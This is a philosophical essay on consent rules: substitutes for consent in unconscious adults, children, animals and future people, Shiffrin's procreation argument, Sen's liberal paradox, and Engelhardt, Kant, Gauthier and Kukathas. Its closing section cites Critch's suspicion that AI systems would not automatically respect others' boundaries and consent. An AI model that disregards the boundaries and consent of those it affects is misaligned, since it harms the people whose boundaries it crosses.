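A defender of the consent rule can reply that it doesn't protect every existing practice. A slaveholder crosses his slaves' boundaries every day without their consent, so the rule condemns slavery however long it has lasted, and freeing the slaves doesn't require his consent. This reply works only if the rule requires consent for crossing someone's boundaries, rather than for anything that lowers their welfare. Otherwise freeing the slaves would require the slaveholder's consent, because it would make him poorer. The reply is much weaker for the valley, where the wrong lies in how the families got the land, not in anything they now do to their neighbours' bodies. The rule can allow redistribution without the families' consent only if the land was never rightfully theirs, and deciding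 that requires a theory of how someone comes to own land and how long an old theft matters.

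## Those who cannot give or refuse consent

A veto is useful only to someone who can say yes or no. Suppose a motorcyclist lies unconscious after a crash, and a surgeon could save his life by opening his skull. He can't agree to the operation, so the consent rule seems to forbid it. By the same reasoning, a father may not pull a splinter out of his baby's foot. Applying the rule only to those who can consent would avoid this, but then it wouldn't forbid sticking pins into the baby.

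In Hohfeld's terms, the baby has a claim that nobody pierce her skin but lacks the power to waive it. If nobody else can waive it either, her doctor may not pierce her skin any more than a sadist may. The counterfactual trigger would let her father remove the splinter, but it would also let a surgeon cure a patient who has refused treatment.

A defender of the rule therefore needs a substitute for consent, and no single substitute works for everyone. The substitute could be the person's earlier wishes, a proxy's decision on her behalf, an estimate of what she would choose, a judgment about her best interests, or her assent, which is a willingness to take part that falls short of consent.

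### An unconscious adult

The motorcyclist could make decisions until an hour ago, so he may have left instructions. If he carries a card on which he agrees to surgery but refuses blood transfusions, the surgeon may operate but may not give him blood. He wrote the card when he was competent and hasn't revoked it, so it has the same force as a spoken decision. If he named his sister as his proxy, she decides for him because he gave her that power.

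According to DeGrazia and Millum's *Autonomy* (2021), only a minority of adults in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have written such instructions. For everyone else, the law determines who decides. Maryland's list starts with the spouse, followed by an adult child, a parent and a sibling. In the United Kingdom, the medical staff decide unless the patient or a court has named someone. The motorcyclist's wife may have the same legal authority as a sister he appointed, but her authority comes from the state rather than from him.

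Suppose he left no instructions but once remarked, "I would never want to be kept on a machine like that." DeGrazia and Millum think a remark like this expresses a preference without exercising a right. If his wife uses it to work out what he would decide, she makes what ethicists call a substituted judgment. Even if she gets it exactly right, she hasn't exercised his right either. This fits Hohfeld's scheme, since people have to use a power for it to change anything, and nobody uses a power just by being predictable. (Writing isn't what makes the difference. If he had told his wife to have the machine switched off, that might well count as an instruction.)

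DeGrazia and Millum value substituted judgments mainly as evidence about a patient's interests, because people are usually good judges of what is good for them. So they would ignore a substituted judgment that is a poor guide to those interests. In their example, an unconscious man needs an X-ray, but he has an exaggerated fear of radiation and would refuse it if he were awake. They think his surrogate should probably agree to the X-ray.

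Anyone who accepts a consent rule should find this uncomfortable. If the man were awake and competent, his doctors would have to respect his refusal, even if his fear were exaggerated. The surrogate could instead follow the decision he would probably make, even if it is foolish, and consider his interests only when there is no evidence of what he would decide. This would stop doctors from taking advantage of his unconsciousness to do what he would never have allowed, though her guess still wouldn't count as his consent.

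### A young child

A two-year-old has left no instructions and has never been able to appoint anyone to decide for her. Even the question of what she would choose is unclear. As she is now, she would refuse a vaccination and have sweets for dinner. What she would choose as an adult depends on how her parents bring her up. A woman raised by violinists may be glad that they made her practise for hours, but she might have been horrified at the idea if farmers had raised her. Parents who ask what their daughter would want are therefore partly predicting the results of their own decisions.

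The usual alternative is to do what is best for the child. DeGrazia and Millum object that nobody can follow this standard literally. A nurse deciding the order of patients in an emergency room can't do what is best for each, because each would do best by going first. They prefer a "reasonable subject" standard, under which the decision should be the one the child would make if she were rational and looked after her own interests within the limits of morality. On this standard, doctors may sometimes enrol a child in a study that carries a risk and won't benefit her.

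But this standard may demand more of children than a consent rule demands of adults. If an adult refuses to join a safe and valuable study, researchers may not take her blood, even if she ought to volunteer. Her child's surrogate can volunteer the child on the ground that a decent person would agree. The child then gives blood because of a moral duty that nobody could enforce against her mother.

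Young children can still show what they want. Doctors often ask a small child's permission to look in her ear, although they will look anyway if she says no. Lillehammer writes in *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case* that one reason to ask people who are likely to choose badly is that it can help them become able to decide for themselves. But consulting someone is different from letting her refuse, and Lillehammer notes that some questions worded as requests for consent are really requests for an opinion. Other questions let a person delay something or change how it is done, but not stop it. A nurse who asks a girl which arm she would like the needle in gives her a real choice, but the girl hasn't consented to the vaccination. If her answer counted as consent, adults could get children's consent to anything by offering them two versions of it.

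Most children will be able to decide for themselves one day, so their parents can leave them any decision that can wait. A girl with appendicitis needs treatment right away, but if her father wants her to have a tattoo, he can wait until she is eighteen.

### An animal

Cats will never be able to consent, but Pepper and Healey argue in *Interspecies Justice* that many animals still have rights to decide some things for themselves. They argue that an agent has a right to decide a matter if it is competent to do so and has a strong enough interest in controlling that matter. In their example, a pig named Esther likes playing with her toys. If she sits resolutely on her bed, the people she lives with would wrong her by forcing her to play, even if playing would be good for her.

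Esther can't consent to a game, though. The philosopher Mark Rowlands suggests that a dog who responds eagerly to "Do you want to go for a walk?" has consented to the walk. Pepper and Healey agree that the dog may understand everything it needs to know about walks. But they think consent requires an intention to waive a right, and that dogs almost certainly have no concept of rights. Wanting something isn't enough. A patient may want an operation, and even hope that her doctor will overrule her, yet refuse it for religious reasons, and then the doctor may not operate. (Someone who thinks that consent is just a matter of not minding would find it easier to say that dogs consent.)

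Animals cannot consent, which seems to support people who want to end all human use of them. Pepper and Healey propose relying on assent instead. An animal assents to an activity when it "wilfully" affirms the activity in a way that others can observe. For example, a dog assents when he picks up his ball and waits at the gate, or lets a person brush him when he could run away. An animal dissents by struggling, hiding or refusing to move. Unlike consent, assent doesn't waive a claim, but it shows that the animal's will favours the activity enough that the activity doesn't violate its right to decide.

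Assent makes an act permissible only if the animal gives it voluntarily and understands enough. The animal must have a real chance to dissent and must not be under threat of violence or deprivation. The higher the stakes, the better the evidence must be, so indifference may be enough for stroking an animal but not for riding it. These conditions are hard to apply. Pepper and Healey say that a dog may reluctantly assent to a bath to avoid being banished to the kitchen, which looks a lot like assent under a threat of deprivation. Kumar's worry about the babysitter is also more serious with animals, because people decide what their animals eat, where they sleep and, through breeding, how docile they are.

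Pepper and Healey test their view with the example of a stray cat called Hubert. During a Canadian winter, Dan opens his door to Hubert, who usually comes in but sometimes prefers to sit in the snow. Pepper and Healey think Hubert understands the dangers of his life outside well enough to decide, so Dan would violate Hubert's rights by forcing him indoors, even though Hubert might get frostbite. Then a deadly virus spreads among the street cats. Hubert resists being caught for a vaccination, but he can't understand what a vaccine is for, and Dan can't explain it. Pepper and Healey conclude that Hubert isn't competent to make this decision and that Dan may catch him.

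Hubert's resistance still matters, because the capture will distress him and getting his way may be good for him in itself. But Dan may now weigh it against the danger of the virus. In another case, a cat called Sorensen is terrified of the vet and needs an operation for a minor complaint. Pepper and Healey think his owner may do best to skip the operation, because the distress could be worse than the complaint. Sorensen gets his way only because his owner judges that this is better for him.

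An animal's consent or refusal counts only on matters the animal can understand, and people decide which matters those are. They may be tempted to judge a cat competent when it goes along with their plans and incompetent when it resists.

### Someone who does not exist yet

A company buries a drum of acid in a field. Eighty years later the drum leaks and burns a ten-year-old girl. The company may have wronged her even though she didn't exist when it acted. Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, gives a good example of how this is possible. Someone builds a robot that will lie dormant for 25 years, then choose a random 20-year-old and forcibly perform cosmetic surgery on him. Pruss thinks the builder violates the autonomy of someone who doesn't exist yet. By the time the robot reaches its victim, he has a claim that nobody operate on his face, and it doesn't matter that he acquired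 it after the builder had finished work.

The builder could have avoided the problem by programming the robot to ask first. Similarly, people who store acid could leave it where later generations can find it and decide what to do with it. But if the drum leaks without warning, the girl will have no chance to refuse.

The substitutes for consent don't help her much. She has expressed no wishes, and nobody knows her character well enough to predict her choices. Pruss thinks parents can give proxy consent before a child exists. For example, a couple who expect to have more children could sign one form that lets surgeons amputate a gangrenous leg from any of them. But when the company buries the drum, even the girl's parents may not have been born. An official who represented future people would have to rely on an idea of what is good for people in general, though the official could fairly safely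 assume that they won't want acid burns.

Parfit made famous another difficulty, the non-identity problem. Large decisions affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. If the company had closed its factory instead of burying the acid, the girl's grandparents might never have met. In that case, on the counterfactual account, burying the acid did her no harm if her life is worth living, because she would not have existed otherwise. Boundary crossing is a better trigger here, since the acid burns her skin whatever would have happened without it.

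### Creating someone

The act of having a child both brings her into existence and exposes her to the burdens of life. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the American philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that this is morally more troubling than people assume. She first distinguished preventing harm from giving benefits. A rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm if this is the only way to save her from something worse. But suppose a rich man wants to give gold to the people of a neighbouring island and, with no way of communicating with them, drops it from a plane. A cube worth $5 million breaks the arm of a man who was already comfortably off. The man admits that he is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the donor still wronged him.

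Her argument about procreation runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to impose serious burdens on someone without her consent, unless this saves her from greater harm.
2. Anyone who creates a person imposes serious burdens on her, such as pain, illness, grief and the certainty of death.
3. She can't consent to these burdens beforehand.
4. Creating her doesn't save her from greater harm, because if she had never existed, nothing bad would have happened to her.
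5. Therefore, creating her wrongs her.

If nothing can outweigh this wrong, the argument leads to antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong. But Shiffrin thought having children could still be permissible overall, though morally hazardous, and that parents may owe their children something for the burdens they impose.

One could reject the first premise. Parents sometimes take a toddler on a miserable ten-hour drive so that she can see the sea, although the holiday doesn't save her from anything. But the drive is a much smaller burden than some of the burdens of life.

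A more common objection is that nobody exists beforehand to be wronged. Pruss's robot example doesn't fully answer it, because the robot's victim would have existed anyway. If the consent rule applies only when someone crosses a boundary, the objection seems correct. Before a child is conceived she has no body, so conceiving her can't intrude on it. But that reasoning would also allow a couple to have a child they know will live in agony for a year and then die. Almost everyone would say they wrong her. She bears the pain once she exists, and they knew she would. So either the consent rule covers creation, or some other rule has to explain what the couple did wrong.

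Another reply to the consent argument, from Pruss, is that parents can consent to a child's creation on her behalf, just as we let them consent to her medical treatment. A critic might object that amputating a gangrenous leg saves a child from a painful death. Pruss answers that parents could still agree to the operation if she were unconscious and would die painlessly without it. The critic might then say that parents may decide only for the years before the child becomes competent. Pruss replies that amputation also affects her whole life, and that this restriction would absurdly forbid a healthy couple to have children but allow a couple whose children would all die painlessly at the age of four.

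These are good replies, but they don't show that proxy consent is enough. Parents can't authorise a surgeon to remove a healthy leg. Their consent works only if the operation is good enough for the child, and the two sides disagree about whether life is good enough to justify its burdens. Even a painless death takes away the rest of an existing child's life, while a couple who decide against having a child take nothing from anyone. Prospective parents are also odd proxies, since they are asking themselves for permission to do what they want.

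Perhaps parents can assume that their child would have agreed to be created, since most people are glad to be alive. Shiffrin thinks this assumption is much weaker than it is in a rescue. Nothing bad happens to the child if her parents don't create her. If they do, her burdens may be severe, and she can't escape them without great hardship. The assumption also isn't based on anything about her in particular. Even if she is later glad to be alive, that might not be enough to justify creating her, because the man with the broken arm was also glad in a way. On Chwang's view of later consent, parents could perhaps rely on a reasonable expectation that their child won't mind, but this offers little to the children who do.

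In *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Magnusson (2026) argues that this appeal to hypothetical consent is less persuasive than it first appears. He says the same of the suggestion that parents can make procreation permissible by compensating their children or keeping the burdens small.

Other philosophers judge procreation by the child's prospects or the parents' duties rather than by consent. Archard (2004), in *Wrongful Life*, argues that it is wrong deliberately to have a child whose life will predictably be of very poor quality, even if that life would be just worth living and the parents could not have a better-off child instead. He thinks the right to procreate covers only children with a reasonable prospect of a minimally decent life. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, find that children with very poor lives rarely meet Feinberg's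 conditions for having been harmed, and appeal instead to a principle of parental responsibility. Archard's threshold fits what most people believe, since it permits most couples to have children but not a couple whose child would live in agony. However, applying it requires knowing what makes a life decent.

### Whose will decides

| Substitute | Who can have it | Does her own will decide? | What others have to judge |
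|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier instructions | Adults who left some | Yes | What the instructions mean |
| A proxy she appointed | Adults who named one | Indirectly, through someone she chose | Whatever she left to the proxy |
| An estimate of her choice | Adults whose values others know | No, though it is based on her values | What she would have decided |
| Assent and dissent | Young children and many animals | Yes, on matters she understands | Which matters she understands |
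| A proxy appointed by law | Anyone with a guardian | No | Usually, what is good for her |
| Best interests | Anyone who exists or will exist | No | What is good for her |

In a rule meant for agents who share no values, it is hard to replace consent with any standard that depends on what is good for someone. Suppose a four-year-old needs a blood transfusion to survive, but her Jehovah's Witness parents refuse it. Her doctors disagree with them about whether the transfusion or death would be worse for her. If she were an adult, she could settle the dispute herself. Leaving the decision to her parents avoids a judgment about what is good for her, but gives her no protection against their mistakes. Letting the doctors overrule them means relying on the doctors' view of what is good for her.

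One could add only a narrow exception, which would permit boundary crossings to prevent death, severe pain or lasting injury. Any earlier instructions from the person would override it, and it would end as soon as she could decide for herself. Many people who disagree about the good life could accept this, although the Witness parents could not. It would allow the operations on the motorcyclist and the girl with appendicitis, and it would let Dan vaccinate Hubert. But it would not allow a father to hold his daughter still for a haircut or make her wear braces to straighten her teeth. Parents do such things all the time, and justifying them requires a much fuller idea of what makes a child's life go well than a rule with minimal content can supply.

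## Agents who disagree about what harm is

The doctors who want to give a child a blood transfusion and the parents who refuse it disagree about what would be worse for her. Agents can also disagree about whether one of them has harmed another at all, and then a consent rule needs some way to decide whose standard counts. Suppose three people live on the same street:

- The believer. He suffers real anguish whenever anyone blasphemes, even if he only learns afterwards that it happened in somebody's kitchen.
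- The stoic. He doesn't care what happens to his body. To him, a broken finger is like a scratch on a rented car.
- The singer. She counts being copied as an injury. If somebody learns to imitate her voice, she feels that he has taken part of her.

A lives next door and wants to know when she has to ask their permission.

### Letting each agent decide

If each agent decides what counts as harm to itself, agent A needs a believer's consent to blaspheme and a singer's consent to imitate her. But A doesn't need a stoic's consent to break his finger, because he doesn't consider that a harm.

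But the believer can gain more protection by coming to care about more things. If he starts to suffer from Sunday dancing too, A can no longer dance on Sundays without asking him. He could come to mind it sincerely by reading sermons against dancing. And if an atheist moves in who suffers just as much from prayer, the believer needs the atheist's permission to pray.

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses an example Bernard Williams used against utilitarianism, in which a majority despises a small minority so much that just knowing the minority is there is very disagreeable to them. If enough people feel this way, removing the minority could increase total happiness. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that nobody's hatred is really that intense. Chang answers that it needn't be, since one can always imagine more haters and fewer victims.

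If a consent rule lets each agent decide what counts as harm to itself, even one neighbour who can't bear the minority has a veto. Each minority family then needs his consent to go on living in its own house. If he refuses, the rule forbids the family to stay, but it also forbids him to remove them without their consent, because that would harm them.

One could ignore preferences about what other people do with their own lives. Chang favours leaving racist and malicious preferences out of the calculation of social welfare. Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* that there is no parity between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone offended that he holds it, just as there is none between an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it. Mill is clearly right about the purse, but only because we already know who owns it. The believer may think that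 God punishes whole towns for blasphemy, and if so, he will think that what A says in her kitchen affects him too.

Feinberg dealt with offence separately from harm in *Offense to Others* (1985). He thought the law could sometimes prohibit seriously offensive conduct, depending on how strong the offence is, how easily people can avoid it, whether they accepted the risk of it, and how valuable the conduct is. He gave less weight to offence that comes from unusual sensitivity. The law might therefore stop a man from shouting blasphemies on a crowded bus but not from muttering them at home. The believer gets some protection but no longer has a veto, because other people decide how much his anguish counts.

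### A shared list

Suppose the street instead adopts a list of harms that require consent: injuring someone's body, locking him up, and taking or damaging his property.

| Agent affected | What A needs consent for, if each agent decides | What A needs consent for, under the list |
|---|---|---|
| The believer | Any blasphemy | Nothing to do with blasphemy |
| The stoic | Nothing to do with his body | Any injury to his body |
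| The singer | Any imitation of her | Nothing to do with imitation |

The list gives the stoic protection he doesn't want, but this burdens him very little because he can waive his claims by putting up a sign that says anyone may break his fingers. The list also helps to protect others from him, since he might break A's finger as a joke if he judged harm by what he would mind himself.

The singer is worse off because she can waive a claim that she has, but can't create one that the list leaves out. She can only ask her neighbours to promise not to imitate her, and they may refuse. A list that is too long is therefore better for the agent it protects than one that is too short. But a long list restricts everyone else. If it included copying, people would need consent to pick up a neighbour's accent, and small children could hardly learn to speak.

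Whoever writes the list also imposes some values. People like the singer might put copying at the top and leave out scratches, while people like the stoic might leave out bodily harm entirely.

Agents can compromise by agreeing on boundaries without agreeing on the reasons for them. Each agent then controls what happens within its own body, home and belongings, and doesn't have to explain its decisions to anyone. The believer can forbid blasphemy in his house, and the singer can refuse to sing for a visitor who wants to learn her style. Neither can extend these powers by objecting more strongly. The neighbours still have to agree where the boundaries are. Chung (2019) points out in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World* that people who all accept that everyone has basic rights may still disagree irreconcilably about which rights each person has. His formal results suggest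 that as people's perspectives diverge, it can quickly become impossible to make social choices that respect those rights.

### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

Even clear boundaries can conflict with what everyone wants. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the idea that some choices should be a person's own, such as whether he sleeps on his back or his belly, even if a "nosey" majority disagrees. It then shows that respecting just two such choices can contradict the rule that unanimous preferences should be followed.

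In Amartya Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

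Suppose society wants to rank the three outcomes.

1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's reading is at stake, so his preference should decide. Nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd's preference should decide. Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it.
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. According to the Pareto principle, an outcome that everybody prefers to another is better, so Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it.

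Together, these judgments form a cycle:

> Prude reads > Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads

Society ranks some other outcome above whichever one it picks. Sen proved that this problem can arise whenever at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. No method of ranking outcomes can respect both those rights and the Pareto principle for every possible set of preferences.

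A consent rule doesn't have to rank outcomes. Nozick replied to Sen that rights don't belong in the ranking. When people exercise their rights, they fix some facts about the world, and society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. Prude exercises his right not to read the book, Lewd exercises his right to read it, and there is no cycle. But Lewd then reads the book, although both men would have preferred Prude to read it.

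The usual reply is that the two can trade. Prude promises to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both prefer this outcome to Lewd reading it. Chang argues that this kind of solution, based on rights people can give up, follows naturally from familiar liberal principles. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, finds nothing illiberal in the result, because liberalism has always let people make silly bargains.

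Sen answered this reply in several later works, including *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He pointed out that both men have reason to cheat. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it, so he can turn the pages while thinking about something else. Lewd can borrow another copy and read it in secret. To enforce the contract, somebody would have to watch them both, which would intrude on their private lives far more than the book does.

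The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave an example that is easier to check, because people can see the colour of a house from the street but not whether Prude is reading. Alice wants a blue house and hates red, and Bob wants a green house and hates yellow. They also hate each other so much that both would rather have her house red and his yellow than hers blue and his green. They could agree to paint their houses that way. But Alice prefers a blue house whatever colour Bob's is, so she gains by repainting hers, and Bob likewise gains by repainting his green.

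A commenter on Holbo's post describes how the state could enforce the agreement. If Lewd reads the book a week later, the state orders him to pay Prude a penalty. If he refuses, it can imprison him, and if he resists, it may use deadly force. Another commenter objects that a private agreement between friends doesn't involve the state at all.

Sen's other answer was that the two men may not want the contract. Lewd may like the idea of Prude reading the book and still think that what Prude reads is none of his business. This is a good reason for Lewd not to offer the deal, but not a reason for anyone to forbid it. If both men want to make a foolish promise, a consent rule lets them. It can also let Prude stop halfway through the book, just as Alfred could back out of his piercing.

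Vallentyne (1989), in *How to combine pareto optimality with liberty considerations*, argues that liberals should define liberty by what people have consented to, not by what they prefer. He shows that even this kind of liberty conflicts with the Pareto principle. For example, Prude might never agree to the trade, even though he would rather have to read the book himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would be delighted to make him, so both men prefer that Lewd force Prude to read it, but a consent rule forbids this because Prude has not given permission. A consent rule can therefore leave everyone with an outcome they like less.

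Sen suggested in 1970 that liberty might ultimately depend on people developing values that respect each other's personal choices, not on rules for social choice. If he was right, even agents who share no other values need to share a respect for each other's personal choices.

### Engelhardt's argument from moral strangers

Engelhardt tried to defend a consent rule without assuming any shared values. His argument in *The Foundations of Bioethics* (second edition, 1996) runs roughly as follows:

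1. Moral strangers don't share enough moral premises to settle their disputes.
2. Without shared premises, neither side can settle a dispute by argument.
3. Force can end a dispute, but it carries no moral authority.
4. Permission is the only remaining source of authority for what they do together.
5. So nobody may act on a moral stranger without permission.

Moral strangers may share more than Engelhardt thought. Almost everyone thinks that agony is bad and that a broken promise needs an excuse. Engelhardt answered that people who care about the same things can still reach opposite conclusions if they rank them differently. That is true of disputes about taxes, but less clearly true of torturing a child for fun, which people condemn on almost any ranking. His argument therefore supports relying on permission in some disputes, but it doesn't show that permission is all moral strangers have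 in common.

Argument can also change someone's mind without shared premises. Suppose a man thinks that his community may burn heretics, but that a neighbouring community may not burn him for his own beliefs. Someone who shares none of his religious views can still show him that he needs to explain the difference. This may not make him tolerant, because he could also become consistent by accepting that his neighbours may burn him, or by insisting that his religion is true and theirs isn't.

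The claim that force carries no moral authority is itself a moral claim. Medieval courts sometimes settled disputes by combat, on the theory that God would let the right side win. A warrior who still believes this thinks victory does carry moral authority. Engelhardt could reply that he is addressing people who want to settle disputes peacefully. His conclusion would then be conditional, since it would say that people who want to deal with moral strangers without force need their permission. The warrior doesn't have that aim, so the argument gives him no reason to ask permission.

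The two sides could also settle a dispute peacefully by tossing a coin, taking a vote or asking a rabbi to decide. Engelhardt can reasonably answer that these methods bind moral strangers only if they agree to use them, so their authority comes from permission too.

The last step is the weakest part of the argument. Even if force carries no moral authority, it doesn't follow that using force is wrong. If moral strangers share no premises, then perhaps a man who attacks his neighbour lacks the authority to do so, but the neighbour also lacks the authority to condemn him. To conclude that force is prohibited, Engelhardt needs a further premise, such as that people should be left alone unless somebody has the authority to interfere with them. This is plausible, but it is a value that moral strangers would have to share.

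The argument also doesn't settle which acts require permission. When A blasphemes in her kitchen, the believer thinks she is acting on the whole town, while A thinks she is acting only on herself. They can agree that nobody may act on others without permission and still disagree about whether A needs permission to blaspheme.

### Holding people to a rule they reject

If nobody may impose on others without their consent, it seems odd to impose the consent rule on people who reject it. *What is the Legal Principle?*, a campaign text for a universal ban on aggression, illustrates this difficulty. It describes the ban as the least that all reasonable people can agree on, but it defines anyone who wishes to aggress as unreasonable, which guarantees agreement by excluding those who disagree. It also holds that subjecting other people to our moral standards violates their self-sovereignty, although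 the ban would itself subject everyone to such a standard.

The objection works against the claim that all moral authority comes from consent, because that claim would have no authority over a burglar who never consented to it.

This objection works less well against a rule that only forbids crossing people's boundaries without their consent. A doesn't cross the burglar's boundary by thinking that he acted wrongly. She does cross it if she pushes him out of her house, but most versions of the rule permit self-defence, which doesn't depend on the attacker's consent. So the rule can apply to the burglar without contradicting itself. But its defenders can then no longer say that it binds people because they agreed to it. They have to explain why people have claims against others crossing their boundaries.

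Engelhardt replied that someone who uses others without permission has no ground to protest when they use force against him, since he can't deny that permission matters and also complain that they didn't ask for his. This is an effective reply to a burglar who calls the police when his victim hits him, but someone who never complains isn't being inconsistent. And even if he has no right to complain, it doesn't follow that others are right to use force against him.

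The harder case is a person who accepts the rule but disagrees about the boundaries. Suppose a herder belongs to a people who think nobody can own grassland. He brings his cattle through a meadow that a farmer has fenced, and the farmer pushes him away. The farmer thinks he is defending his property, but the herder thinks the farmer has attacked him for walking across open country, so he pushes back. Both accept a rule against using force on others without their consent, and both appeal to self-defence. To settle the dispute, they need a reason for drawing the boundary in one place rather than another.

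### Equal freedom

Kant offers such a reason. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he held that every person has one innate right, to be independent of constraint by other people's choices, as far as this is compatible with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. Ripstein developed the idea in *Force and Freedom* (2009). On his reading, a person is free if nobody else is her master, so that she decides which of her purposes to use her means for, including her body. Other people wrong her if they use her means without her permission or destroy them, but not if they only change the surroundings in ways that make her means less useful, as a rival baker does.

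This gives fairly clear answers on A's street. When she blasphemes in her kitchen, she uses none of the believer's means. If he could forbid her to speak, he would control her mouth and to that extent be her master. She needs the stoic's permission to break his finger because it is his, whether or not he cares about it. A may imitate the singer because she does it with her own throat. The singer would object that her style is also her own. Kant's principle doesn't refute her directly, but under it she would have to explain what freedom everyone else would have if people owned every way of speaking that others had learned from them.

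The burglar's claim to be free to enter A's house also fails under this principle, because he could not grant everyone the same freedom without losing control over his own house. Kant thought that using force to stop him is consistent with freedom because it prevents an interference with freedom. But a tyrant who thinks that he alone deserves to be free can reject Kant's argument without contradicting himself, because it assumes equality, which he rejects. So equal freedom justifies the rule only among agents who accept that none of them is entitled to rule the others.

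Equal freedom also leaves some disputes about land unsettled. The farmer could say everyone is equally free to fence an empty meadow, and the herder could say everyone is equally free to walk across it. Kant thought claims to land remain provisional until people live under a public authority that can settle such disputes for everyone. He also thought people who can't avoid living side by side may force each other to submit to such an authority. Many defenders of consent rules would find this hard to accept, because the state's authority then wouldn't depend on each person's actual consent.

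Thinking of freedom as the absence of a master doesn't remove the conflict in Sen's example either. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold a similar view, that a person is unfree if others have the power to interfere with him as they please. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this kind of freedom is formally very close to Sen's and faces a version of the same paradox.

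### Mutual advantage

One could instead try to show that each agent would gain by following the rule, as the philosopher David Gauthier tried to do in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that rational agents who care only about their own aims still have reason to keep agreements with others who keep them, because agents known to cheat miss out on cooperation. This argument would suit agents with different values well. A paperclip collector and a monk don't have to value each other's projects, or even freedom, to see that they both lose by fighting.

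But the argument gets weaker as the agents' power becomes more unequal. Suppose A and B have 50 units of resources each. If they leave each other alone and trade, each ends up with 60. If they fight, they destroy 20 units, and the winner takes the remaining 80.

| A's chance of winning | A's average result from fighting | B's average result from fighting | What A prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | Peace |
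| 75% | 60 | 20 | Neither |
| 95% | 76 | 4 | Fighting |

If A has a 95% chance of winning, she does better by attacking than by keeping a peace that leaves them with 60 each. They could still make a deal that benefits both, since fighting is wasteful. If B pays A 30 of his 60 every year, he has 30 left instead of an average of 4 from fighting, and A has 90 instead of 76. But B is paying A not to attack him, so his agreement would be invalid under a consent rule. Mutual advantage therefore supports an agreement between unequal agents without supporting a consent rule.

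Gauthier responded to this problem by requiring bargaining to start from a position in which nobody has made himself better off by making others worse off, so A can't count what she could gain by attacking. He illustrated the point with a story about masters who spend a great deal on controlling their slaves, and so offer to free them if they will go on serving voluntarily. Both sides would be better off than under slavery. But once the masters give up force, the former slaves have no reason to keep an agreement they made only because of it.

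This explains why masters may be foolish to free their slaves and expect the same service, but not why they should free them if coercing them is easy. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Hume had reached a similar conclusion in 1751 about imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were too weak to make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently but that justice would not restrain us.

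Uncertainty about power can help the weaker side. If A doesn't know whether she or B will be stronger in twenty years, she has a reason to support a rule that would protect her as well. But an agent that is sure of staying stronger has no such reason, and others need protection from that agent most.

### Communities with their own rules

Since neither ground settles every detail, one could leave the details to separate communities. *What is the Legal Principle?* takes this approach to "gray areas", where reasonable people disagree about how to apply the ban on aggression. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas proposed a more radical version in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Each community lives by its own standards, and its authority depends on its members' willingness to accept it. He argues that members must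 be free to leave, but that the state should not make their community liberal.

This could help the neighbours on A's street a great deal. The believer could live where nobody blasphemes, the singer where nobody copies anyone, and A wherever she liked. Each community could have a detailed rule about consent without having to persuade the others to accept it.

Living on separate islands wouldn't solve every dispute, because the islands would still affect each other. Smoke can drift between them, and the believer may suffer just as much when he hears about blasphemy on another island. The communities need at least one common rule about what they may do to each other, and they may disagree about that rule for the same reasons individuals did.

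A common rule also has to guarantee that people can leave, even though they can lose almost everything they have by leaving. Hutterites, for example, are Christians who hold property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada decided that members who had been expelled from a Hutterite colony after joining another church had no right to a share of the colony's property. A Hutterite who is thinking of leaving may therefore have to start again with no money and without the people he grew up with.

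Kukathas replies that having a lot to lose makes it harder to decide to leave but doesn't make anyone less free to do so. He is right in one sense, since a man who stays because he loves his family is not a prisoner. But if the colony keeps property that is rightfully his, it resembles a thief who will return your medicine only if you pay. Whether members stay voluntarily therefore depends partly on what they are entitled to take with them. If each community decided that for itself, it could keep as much as it liked from anyone who left.

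Children born on an island, however, never chose to live there. Kukathas accepts that some communities would leave children illiterate, arrange their marriages or deny them ordinary medical treatment. A ten-year-old can't leave, and by the time she is old enough, she may be unable to read and already have children of her own. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that girls in some patriarchal communities have much less chance of leaving than boys, even though they may have more reason to want to. They often get less schooling and marry younger.

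Defenders of the archipelago could require every community to teach children to read and tell them about life elsewhere. That would make the freedom to leave more real, but some communities would regard it as an attack on their way of life. People who leave also need somewhere to go, and they will have nowhere if every other community may refuse them. The proposal therefore needs a shared standard of what children are owed and at least one positive duty towards strangers, even if it leaves everything else to the communities.

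### Alien and artificial minds

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, extends these questions to minds very different from ours. In *Acausal Normalcy* (2023), he suggests that civilisations that can't communicate might still arrive at some of the same norms by reasoning about what others would accept. He thinks norms about respecting boundaries are good candidates, because living things depend on boundaries such as cell membranes and skin. Respecting a boundary, in his sense, means that how one approaches it depends on the consent of whoever is on the other side. For example, aliens should in some way get our consent before visiting Earth. Critch doesn't argue for this at length, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms. Agents would also still have to settle which boundaries require consent, since bacteria have membranes too and people kill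 them with antibiotics.

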